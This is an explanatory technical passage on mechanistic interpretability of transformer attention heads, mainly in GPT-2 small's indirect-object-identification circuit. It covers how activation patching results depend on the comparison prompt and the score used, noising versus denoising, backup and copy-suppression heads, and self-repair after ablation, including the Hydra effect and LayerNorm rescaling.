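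Comparing two replacements can reveal more about a head than using either alone. If zero ablation has a large effect and mean ablation a small one, the head probably matters for the constant part of its output, or zero is a damaging value. If resampling has a large effect and the optimal constant a small one, a wrong output from the head can hurt the model's performance, but the model can perform nearly as well without the head's information.

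Mean ablation would be an easy way to learn more about the five heads Huang picked out by zero ablation on the list-copying task. If replacing them with their means over many word lists did little harm, the three heads in layer 0 would probably be supplying something the model uses for every list. If it did as much harm as zero ablation, their output would have to depend on the words in the list, and a copying role would become more plausible.

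## The same heads under different comparison prompts

The effect of resampling a head depends on the prompt that supplies its new output. If the head writes the same vector on both prompts, the swap changes nothing and the measured effect is zero, even if the model relies heavily on the head. Patching can therefore detect only heads whose output differs between the two prompts.

This is why Wang and colleagues took their replacements from sentences with three different names, such as Anna, Tom and Paul. Replacements from other IOI sentences would have kept the signal that a name repeats.

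Heimersheim and Nanda compare several ways to alter an IOI sentence. If the original names are Mary, John and John, in that order, the choices look like this:

| Names in the comparison prompt | What differs from the original |
|---|---|
| Anna, Tom, Tom | the names, but not which position repeats |
| John, Mary, Mary | the right answer, but not its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | the right answer and its position |
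| Mary, John, Anna | whether any name repeats |
| Anna, Tom, Paul | the names, and whether any name repeats |

They recommend small differences between prompts for finding out what each head tracks, and large ones for testing a finished circuit, which should work when everything it is supposed to handle varies. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says the comparison prompt "essentially defines the task". The study uses two kinds of comparison prompt, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content.

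A comparison prompt can also serve as a control. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) takes some replacement outputs from a prompt that follows the same rule as the intended source but contains different random tokens. If these outputs still help the model, the heads must carry information that doesn't depend on the particular tokens.

### Recognising a number and knowing which number

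Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", using numbers from 0 to 100. The model usually continues with a somewhat larger number. They replaced each head's output with its output on one of two altered versions of the input. One version had a different number, and the other had random noise added, so that the number might no longer register as a number.

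| Heads replaced | Probability of a number, after noise | Probability of a number, after a number swap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help the model detect that the token before the hyphen is a number. That would explain both columns, since swapping in a different number still leaves a number before the hyphen.

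The description fits head 6.1 better than head 5.6. Replacing 6.1's output with its output on a prompt containing a different number barely changed the model's predictions (a KL divergence of 0.003). The same replacement for 5.6 had a larger effect (0.011), mostly on which number the model predicted, so 5.6 seems to carry a little information about the number's value too.

Other heads carry most of that information. Heads 8.8 and 9.1 accounted for 72.8% of the effect when only they kept their normal outputs and every other head received its output for a different number. Eight heads accounted for 98.0%. A researcher who used only number swaps would leave 6.1 out of the circuit. That is correct when studying how the model uses the number's value, but 6.1 should be included when studying why the model predicts a number at all.

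The proposed role is still tentative, partly because noise can disrupt a head in ways unrelated to numbers. Replacing the number with an ordinary word would be a cleaner test.

### Noise, real names and the choice of score

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with real replacement words as ways to alter a prompt, on several tasks. For IOI, they ran GPT-2 small on an altered sentence, replaced one head's output with its output on the original sentence, and measured how much this restored the original answer. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

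| Change to the sentence | Score | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise on second "John" | logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise on second "John" | probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
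| "Mary" and first "John" become random names | logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

The choice of names to change made the biggest difference. Changing the second "John" revealed three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one name mover. Changing the other two names revealed all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads.

The circuit explains this fairly well. In "When Anna and Tom went to the store, John gave a drink to", restoring a name mover's output adds "Mary" directly to the prediction. Restoring an S-inhibition head's output mostly changes how the name movers divide their attention between Anna and Tom, which barely raises "Mary" relative to "John". If the altered sentence still contains both Mary and John, the same head can shift the name movers' attention back to Mary.

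With noise, head 0.10 appears to hurt the model's performance, although it helped in the path patching experiments. This head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy vector directly, and its attention to the first "John" largely disappears. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanism as well as removing information. The name movers put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary" in the original sentences, but after noise they put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John".

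An even split of attention is weak evidence of damage on its own, because a working model might also split its attention evenly if it couldn't identify the repeated name. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads gave stronger evidence. This recovered the whole logit difference (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) when a real name had replaced "John", but only about half of it (0.49) when noise was used instead.

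Zhang and Nanda also tested the task of completing a range of years with a later year. Noise and replacement again found different heads, and they consider the noise results unreliable. But head 6.1, one of those that appeared only with noise, seemed to help when they scored the probability of a valid year. A head that helps the model recognise numbers should appear only with noise, because noise can remove the signal that a token is a number, while replacing one year with another can't. When they scored valid years against invalid ones by logit difference, 6.1 seemed to hurt, so it isn't simply a head that helps with the task.

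The choice of score affects which harmful heads are detected. When the second "John" is replaced with "Mary", the model gives the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so no head can lower it by more than that. The detection threshold for harmful heads was a drop of 0.027, which excluded head 11.10, with a drop of 0.022. With three unrelated names, the starting probability is 0.0005, and the probability score misses both negative name movers. The logit difference can still detect them because logits have no lower limit.

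Zhang and Nanda recommend real replacement words with the logit difference, and noise only when no suitable words line up with the original tokens.

### Noising and denoising an AND pair and an OR pair

Zhang and Nanda used denoising, which restores normal outputs in an altered run, while most of the IOI experiments use noising, which puts altered outputs into a normal run. Heimersheim and Nanda show with two small examples why the two methods can identify different heads.

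Suppose heads A and B both feed a later head C, and only C affects the answer directly. The logit difference is 3 when C is active and 0 when it isn't. All three heads are active on the original prompt and inactive on the comparison prompt.

If C needs both A and B (an AND pair), patching one head at a time gives:

| Head patched | Logit difference after noising (normally 3) | Logit difference after denoising (normally 0) |
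|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 |

If either A or B is enough (an OR pair), the results are:

| Head patched | Logit difference after noising (normally 3) | Logit difference after denoising (normally 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 |

Noising finds all three heads in the AND pair but only C in the OR pair. Denoising does the reverse. Researchers often describe noising as a test of which components are necessary and denoising as a test of which are sufficient, as in the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models. Both terms need qualifying, because neither A nor B is necessary on its own in the OR pair, yet C needs at least one of them. C is sufficient in the AND pair only because its restored output already contains the results of A and B.

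The AND pattern resembles a chain in which a later head depends on an earlier one, and the OR pattern resembles heads that can substitute for each other. This matches the interaction measurements of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who subtracted the denoising effect from the noising effect. For A, this difference is +3 in the AND pair and −3 in the OR pair. In GPT-2 small, the difference was positive for S-inhibition head 8.6 and negative for name mover head 9.9.

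However, the pattern also depends on the comparison prompt. Denoising 8.6 had almost no effect when all three names were unrelated to the originals, but it clearly helped when Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John". Restoring the head helps only if the sentence lets it steer attention towards "Mary". The second comparison prompt already does, so restoring the head is enough. The AND relation between 8.6 and the names still holds, but the experiment no longer varies the names.

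### Sorting connections by running both directions

Chen and colleagues use the difference between the two directions to classify the connections in a circuit. They search for one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then compare them:

- **AND:** connections found only by noising
- **OR:** connections found only by denoising
- **ADDER:** connections found by both, because each makes its own contribution to the receiver

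Both removing and restoring a head in an ADDER change the output, because the heads' contributions add. In a small test network, two heads contribute 1 and 1.5, so the output is 2.5 with both. Removing one head lowers the output to 1.5 or 1, and restoring one alone raises it from zero to 1 or 1.5.

Common search methods use only noising and can miss one or both inputs to an OR. ACDC, which removes connections one by one, keeps one of the two inputs, and the search order determines which. Edge attribution patching estimates each connection's effect with all the others intact, so it finds neither. Chen and colleagues repeated each search 30 times on IOI in GPT-2 small. With circuits of 1,000 connections, using both noising and denoising reduced the average number of differences between two ACDC circuits by about 22. Removing the combined circuits also damaged performance more than removing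 noising-only circuits of the same size, which suggests that the combined circuits included more of the alternatives.

They then compared the connections with the groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had named. The comparison prompts replaced the second "John" with an unrelated name. AND connections into a head usually came from different groups. For example, name movers needed both S-inhibition heads and induction heads. OR connections mostly came from a single group, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The final output added the contributions of the three name movers.

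This supports the grouping, since heads with the same label often have interchangeable effects on the heads that read their output. Chen and colleagues report that induction heads need input from duplicate-token heads as well as previous-token heads, which is harder to reconcile with the original circuit. Wang and colleagues describe duplicate-token and induction heads as working in parallel, and their path patching found no significant effect on the induction heads' queries.

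The ADDER result for name movers is also compatible with their negative interactions, because the two experiments change different things. Replacing a name mover's whole output lets later heads respond and make up for the loss. Cutting only its connection to the final stream leaves the later heads' inputs unchanged, so they don't compensate, and the final stream adds the heads' outputs together.

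One weakness of the classification is that it depends on the sizes of the two circuits. If the denoising circuit is much smaller, it will leave out some ADDER connections, which then count as AND. Chen and colleagues deal with this by giving the circuits about the same number of connections, after testing different sizes against a 100-connection circuit. But two circuits of equal size must contain equal numbers of AND and OR connections, whatever the model is doing, so we can learn little about the model from those proportions. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their combined circuits are not noticeably more faithful than ordinary ones.

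### When the right answer repeats too

So far the comparison prompt has changed while the task stayed the same. Changing the original prompts as well can show whether a head's label describes its behavior in general or only on the sentences used to name it.

Nainani and colleagues used sentences that repeat both names by adding a remark such as "Mary was happy" before the second "John". The isolated circuit's high scores on these sentences were a side effect of the ablation, so they repeated the path patching to find out what the full model does. They found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads, and no new heads of comparable importance. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads still mattered.

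The main change was in the connections. The heads that detect the repeated "John" also detect the repeated "Mary", and their output reaches the S-inhibition heads from both places. At "John" this helps the model, and at "Mary" it hurts. Nainani and colleagues added 10 connections to the original 110 for each extra "Mary":

| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Original circuit | With added connections |
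|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The new connections bring the circuit much closer to the model when "Mary" appears three times. When the name appears twice, the improvement is small, with the circuit going from 0.60 too high to 0.50 too low.

Nainani and colleagues report that the new circuits reuse 100% of the original heads. But they built the new circuits by adding connections to the old one, so this figure doesn't show that all 26 heads are still needed. The path patching results are better evidence of reuse, at least for the main groups.

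How the model chooses between two repeated names is still unclear. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John", while 8.6 divides its attention about equally between "John" and "Mary". This could explain why the model still tends to answer "Mary". In these sentences, though, the second "John" always comes after the last "Mary", so 7.3 and 7.9 might be attending to whichever name was repeated most recently.

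The model also does better when "Mary" is the first name in the sentence. Nainani and colleagues trace this to previous-token head 2.2, which attends much more strongly to whichever name comes first, while the other previous-token head, 4.11, attends to both about equally. The researchers chose 2.2 partly for its causal effects, but the evidence that it causes this difference is mainly its attention pattern. Replacing 2.2's output with its output from a sentence with the names in the other order would test this more directly.

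The label "name mover" still fits, because those heads still copy names into the answer. "S-inhibition" is accurate for the sentences Wang and colleagues studied but too narrow in general, because the heads also suppress "Mary" when that name is repeated. Nainani and colleagues call them "inhibition heads". In ordinary IOI sentences the subject is always the only repeated name, so experiments on those sentences alone could not have shown whether the heads suppress the subject or any repeated name. For this reason, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the definition of a behaviour.

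## Backup heads: what appears when the name movers are removed

Wang and colleagues had found several heads for each main role in the IOI circuit, so they checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated the three they knew of (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) at once. These heads had the largest positive direct effects in the model, but ablating them reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the first round of path patching in the damaged model to see which heads now affected the logits directly. The two negative name movers did less harm than before, and one of them, 10.7, now helped. Some heads that had made small positive contributions now made the largest ones. A few of these were already labeled S-inhibition heads. They named the rest "backup name movers" and kept the eight with an effect above 2%. They call this threshold arbitrary and report that the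 exact choice of heads had little effect on the circuit's behavior.

The eight heads have less in common than their shared name suggests. In the intact model they behave like this:

| Heads | Attend mostly to | Write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | "Mary" | "Mary", as name movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | "Mary" and the first "John" equally | both names |
| 11.2 | the first "John" | "John" |
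| 9.7 | the second "John" | unclear |

The paper's main text describes head 9.7 as copying "John", while the appendix describes it as writing "negatively". Head 11.2 favors the wrong name in the intact model, so it must behave differently after the name movers are removed in order to help.

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't be backups in that sense. All heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so these two receive nothing from 9.6 or 9.9, or from 10.0 in the next layer. Removing the name movers leaves the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7 unchanged and can only affect how later MLPs and the final LayerNorm process them. The 2% threshold applied to a head's effect after the removal, not to the increase in that effect, so a head that always helps a little could pass it. Head 9.0 looks like a weak name mover that Wang and colleagues noticed only after removing the strong ones.

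### Copy suppression

Part of the compensation comes from the negative name movers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues give the example "All's fair in love and" in *Copy Suppression* (2023). Earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" again because the word is already in the text. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". They call this copy suppression and argue that it is 10.7's main function on any text.

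The head's weights support both halves of the description. If the model is predicting a token, head 10.7 should attend to earlier copies of that token. McDougall and colleagues built a query from each token's unembedding row and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was the token's own key. They also calculated what the head writes when it attends to a given token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

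They then removed everything from 10.7's direct effect except copy suppression. They kept its output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowers the token's own logit. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence on web text. This figure slightly overstates the evidence for copy suppression, because the same filters preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads. In a stricter test, they recomputed the head's attention using only the predicted tokens, which preserved 25% of the effect, or 61% after some fitted adjustments. Copy suppression is still a much broader and better tested description than "negative name mover".

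In an IOI sentence, the name movers write "Mary" into the stream, which leads the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 to attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Without the name movers, there is less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing only the name movers' input to these two heads with values from sentences containing three unrelated names. The heads then divided their attention almost evenly between "Mary" and the first "John", with a difference of 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. This explains why they stop doing harm, but not why 10.7 began to help in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

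To measure how much of the compensation this accounts for, McDougall and colleagues compared each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before the removal ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$):

$$\text{share of self-repair} = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

If all later contributions together rise by 2, a negative head that goes from −1 to −0.4 accounts for 0.6 of that rise, or 30%. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%. According to the text, this was measured after ablating all three name movers, but a figure caption mentions only those in layer 9. If 10.0 was still working, it could have compensated for the other two, and the remaining 61% would then include the increase in its contribution.

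Backup also occurs among the negative heads. Head 10.7 lowers a token's logit, which leaves less for 11.10 to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more.

### How backup heads respond

Backup heads reach the same result by the opposite route. When the name movers copy "Mary", the backup heads attend to "Mary" less:

| Head type | Attention to "Mary" once the name movers are gone | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
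|---|---|---|
| Negative | falls | lowers its logit |
| Backup | rises | raises its logit |

Both changes raise the logit difference. McDougall and colleagues found the same contrast in the weights. For 141 names, they calculated how the output of a name mover that had just copied a name would change a later head's attention to that name, relative to the other names. This relative attention would increase in the negative heads and decrease in the backup heads.

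Something in the name movers' output other than the prediction itself suppresses the backup heads, but McDougall and colleagues don't know what it is. When they removed the prediction, the part of the output that points along the unembedding row for "Mary", from the queries of later heads, most backup heads hardly changed. Adding more of it to the queries of the negative heads made them attend more to "Mary", as expected, but adding it to those of the backup heads didn't produce the corresponding fall in their attention. Even the negative heads depend to some extent on the unidentified part of the output.

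### Finding the heads that take over

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a general way to search for backup heads. The researcher supplies a set $S$ of heads to remove, here the three name movers. The method then ablates every other head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with $S$ already removed, and measures how much larger the effect is with $S$ removed.

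Let $z_0$ be the intact model's logits and $z_M$ the logits after ablating the heads in $M$. The two effects are

$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

and the score is the growth in their size:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

Gong and colleagues calculate the size $\mathcal{E}$ as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and average this over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change because it does not affect the probabilities. The method does not require a correct answer because it measures the change in the whole prediction, not just in the two names.

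Subtracting the first effect matters because a head that is always important will also have a large effect after the removal. Gong and colleagues also prove that the signed change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads, including those that involve two or three removed heads at once.

They show with a small construction why measurements on the intact model may not be enough. Let $q$ be 1 while the name movers are working and 0 once they are gone, and let $b$ be 1 while a backup head is working and 0 when a researcher ablates it. With numbers filled in for their general formula, the lead of "Mary" over "John" is

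$$\text{lead} = 3\,[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,]$$

When $q = 1$, the lead is 3 for any value of $b$, so ablating the backup has no effect and the slope of the lead with respect to $b$ is zero. Ablating a head that doesn't appear in the formula also has no effect, and its slope is also zero. If the two heads are equally active, any score based only on a head's activity, slope and single ablation will be the same for both. When $q = 0$, the lead is $3b$, so ablating the backup lowers the lead by 3, while ablating the other head still has no effect.

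The proof covers only those three kinds of measurement. It doesn't rule out finding a dormant backup from its weights, its attention pattern or its similarity to the name movers, and some of these methods work well in practice.

### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small and checked how high the eight documented backups ranked. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, with 0.5 being chance. All eight backups are in layers 9 to 11, so a score can get a high AUC just by favoring late layers. The last column therefore ranks only the heads in those layers.

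| Ranking heads by | Removes the name movers? | AUC | AUC, layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | no | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| Best gradient-based score | no | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| Activity that varies with the name movers' | no | 0.93 | 0.776 |
| Attention from END to "Mary" | no | 0.96 | 0.788 |
| Effect after the removal | yes | 0.758 | – |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | yes | 0.941 | 0.909 |

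The paper mainly compares conditional co-ablation, which scores 0.941, with the best standard measure of a head's importance in the intact model, which scores 0.665. However, simply looking for heads that attend to "Mary" would do slightly better than 0.941 without removing anything. The last column favors conditional co-ablation more clearly, because much of the attention score's success comes from which layer a head is in. Looking at attention to "Mary" also requires knowing what a name mover does, whereas conditional co-ablation requires only the list of heads to remove.

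The AUC changes little with the replacement value (0.974 with mean ablation, 0.961 with resampling), but it does depend on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and size of the disturbance. When they removed one of these sets instead of the name movers, the AUC averaged about 0.40.

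The ranking had an AUC of 0.941 but was less accurate at the top, which is the part a researcher would follow up. Only four of the eight documented backups were in the top eight, and six were in the top 20. This isn't necessarily a failure, since the documented list came from an arbitrary threshold and includes two heads whose output can't respond to removing the name movers.

### What the heads contribute after the removal

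Gong and colleagues also measured how the direct contributions to the logit difference shift when the name movers go:

| Source | Intact | Name movers set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the logit difference starts at 2.57 and falls by 11% after ablation, compared with 3.56 and 5% in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The starting points must differ because of the prompts, since nothing has been ablated at that stage. Gong and colleagues used a single template, in which the right name always comes first, while Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and both orders. The larger fall could also reflect Gong and colleagues' use of zero ablation instead of mean ablation.

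The backup heads' contribution triples, rising by 1.11, while the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rises by 1.17. The backup heads therefore provide slightly less than half of the attention heads' compensation. The other 133 include heads 10.7 and 11.10, so weaker copy suppression is probably a large part of their increase.

Ablation also suggests that the heads compensate for one another. Removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, and removing only the eight backup heads lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30, about twice the sum of the effects of removing each head individually. Half of the original 2.57 still remains, so other heads can also favor the right name.

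### Freezing the response

A head's contribution could grow without mattering much if other heads would have compensated for the missing name movers anyway. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held eight chosen heads at their outputs from the intact model. These heads still contributed what they normally do but couldn't respond to the removal. If the logit difference falls further than it does when the eight heads are free to respond, their response was part of the compensation.

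In a second test, they added the chosen heads to a circuit that lacked backups and measured its incompleteness, defined here as the difference between how much the circuit and the full model each lose without the name movers. In a third, they ablated the chosen heads together with the name movers. For each prompt, they measured how far the logit difference was from its value when the documented backups were ablated instead of the chosen heads.

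| Eight heads chosen by | Documented backups among them | Extra loss when frozen | Incompleteness | Distance from documented removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Effect after the removal | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Activity similar to the name movers' | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| Best gradient-based score | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
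| Chance | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

The incompleteness was 0.47 without any added heads, so the heads found by conditional co-ablation halved it. They also did slightly better than the documented backups on the first two tests.

Neither of those tests identifies backups by itself, though. The heads with the largest effects after the removal gave the lowest incompleteness, but freezing them had almost no effect. The gradient-based score picked no documented backups, yet freezing the heads it picked did more than twice as much damage as freezing the documented ones. Gong and colleagues use the third test to separate these cases and call their own result a close match. That description seems generous, since their heads are at a distance of 0.99 and random heads are at 1.24. Their heads are the nearest to the documented backups on this test, but they are clearly a different set.

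Freezing the documented backups causes a loss of 0.57, about half of the 1.11 by which their contribution had grown. Other heads presumably make up for some of the missing contribution, as they do when the name movers are removed.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues tested four groups of heads on three kinds of prompt each, and compared every candidate's score with the loss from freezing it. The two agreed in direction in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more that the method had chosen. In all eight, this did more damage than removing ten random heads, but it did more damage than removing the next ten induction heads in only five.

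### A kind of head, or a response to one intervention?

In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda lists what the backup heads do outside the IOI task among the open questions. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) partly answers this by reporting that, on more general text, backup heads move names even while the name movers are intact. So these heads don't exist only to compensate for damage, though in IOI sentences they mostly don't move names while the name movers are intact.

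Rushing and Nanda also gave the backup heads the residual stream as it was when it reached the name movers, before later components had added to it. The backup heads then began to move names in IOI sentences as well. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to the same cue, and that the name movers usually respond first and erase it. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that something other than the prediction of "Mary" suppresses the backup heads.

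A head's weights are the same whether or not other heads are working, so they can be used to test what kind of head it is. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) use a score much like Wang and colleagues' copy score, but calculate it without running the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, this score correlated at 0.95 with how often the heads promoted the name in real prompts. In one model, removing the highest-scoring heads cut accuracy on a name-copying task from 100% to 24%, while removing random heads had no effect. This method finds both active and dormant name-copying heads, but it can't show when a head will attend to a name.

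Gong and colleagues used a similar idea to check that their results didn't depend on labels derived from removing the name movers. They listed the heads in GPT-2 small that attend to "Mary" from the last token and whose weights copy names, then ranked them by direct contribution in the intact model. The top three were the three name movers. Excluding heads that came close to these left five weak contributors. Three are documented backups, and the other two, 11.1 and 11.6, have no label in the original circuit. With the name movers removed, freezing these five caused a drop of 0.51, compared with 0.13 for similar heads from the same layers.

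For these heads, "backup" describes how much they contribute relative to other heads more than it describes a distinct kind of head. GPT-2 small has a family of heads that copy names, and three of them do most of the copying on IOI sentences. When those three are removed, weaker members of the family contribute more. For example, 10.6 already puts 0.29 of its attention on "Mary" in the intact model, and its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after the removal. Heads such as 11.2, which normally favors "John", don't fit this account. They are labeled backups almost entirely because of what they did after one removal.

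In the companion post *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, Wang and colleagues note that components can appear to behave identically when researchers study only one task. They think training is unlikely to produce exact duplicates, and that heads with different uses more likely overlap on a narrow set of sentences. If so, heads 10.6 and 9.9 should behave differently on some text, and a researcher who found that text could give 10.6 a role that doesn't depend on first removing another head.

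## Self-repair across whole models: how large it is and what causes it

Wang and colleagues found backup heads while studying one task in one small model. They guessed that dropout caused them. Dropout is a training technique that sets random activations to zero so that a network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. If so, models trained without dropout shouldn't compensate for missing parts. Later studies tested this guess, measured self-repair on ordinary text and looked for its causes.

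### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without any dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP at the last token with its output on other prompts, and recorded the logit of the model's original top prediction.

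McGrath and colleagues expected a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Some late MLPs that had been lowering the top prediction also lowered it less. They call the later attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

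In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The ablated layer's direct effect best predicted the response at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variation, though the 92% doesn't measure how much of the loss was restored. Nearly all of the response at layer 23 came from the MLPs, so compensation by other attention heads better describes the earlier layers.

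A pair of toy examples shows why the difference matters for roles. Suppose a layer writes 2 towards the answer:

- **Erasure:** a later layer writes −2 whenever the first writes 2, and 0 when the first is gone. The sum is always 0.
- **Self-repair:** a later layer writes 0 while the first is working, and 2 when it is gone. The sum is always 2.

Ablating the first layer has no total effect either under erasure, where the layer never influences the answer, or under self-repair, where it normally supplies the whole answer.

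The experiment refutes dropout as a general explanation, though dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest instead that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that can compensate for the loss. They call this a conjecture and didn't test it.

### Measuring self-repair on ordinary text

Whole layers are a crude unit, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text. They resampled each head's output from unrelated text and measured two changes in the logit of the correct next token: the actual change, and the change in the head's direct effect (DE). The difference is their measure:

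$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The ablation replaces the head's output with one from unrelated text, whose direct effect is close to zero, so the head's direct effect changes by about −0.5. Self-repair is then about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

This is the head's indirect effect with the sign reversed, if the indirect effect includes any change in the final LayerNorm, so it can't distinguish the two toy cases above. It also needs careful interpretation for heads that work through other heads. The invented steerer had a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 2.4, so its self-repair would be −2.4. Rushing and Nanda treat negative values for helpful heads as "downstream breakage", but for the steerer the value would only reflect how it normally works.

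On a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data, many heads changed the logit less when ablated than their direct effect would suggest. The same was true in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda also looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair there too, but it was rarely complete.

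Self-repair varies widely around these averages. When one head is ablated, the model might restore almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. In the second case, ablating a helpful head improves the prediction. Some heads showed no clear relation between direct effect and logit change, including head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, which had large direct effects on some tokens. A rule such as "the model restores 70% of a late head's effect" therefore fails for individual heads and tokens.

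### Repair by rescaling

Some of this compensation happens without any later component changing its output. In Pythia-1B, heads in the last layer showed self-repair even though no attention layer or MLP comes after them, only the final LayerNorm.

Let $\sigma$ be the number LayerNorm divides by in the normal run and $\sigma'$ the number after ablation. In the simplest case, where only the head's own output changes, the new logit is $(\sigma/\sigma')(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE})$. Subtracting the old logit gives

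$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If ablation makes the final stream shorter, $\sigma'$ is smaller than $\sigma$ and LayerNorm amplifies what remains. For example, with a logit of 10, a head whose direct effect is 0.5 and a ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ of 1.02, the first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. This is 0.19 less than the direct effect, so a 2% change in scale has produced a self-repair of 0.19.

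Removing a head usually does shorten the stream. When a head strongly predicts the right word, other components are probably writing in a similar direction, so the head's output adds to the stream's length. Rushing and Nanda checked this for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The stream got shorter on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct logit, even though that head had been helping.

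They estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they warn against reading much into the number. They calculated it from the tokens with the largest direct effects, counting values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%. If rescaling restored 60% of the direct effect on one token and made the loss 60% worse on another, this method would give an average of 30% instead of zero. They also sometimes describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and later changes restore 0.6 of it, with 0.3 coming from rescaling, then rescaling accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair.

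### Neurons that stop erasing

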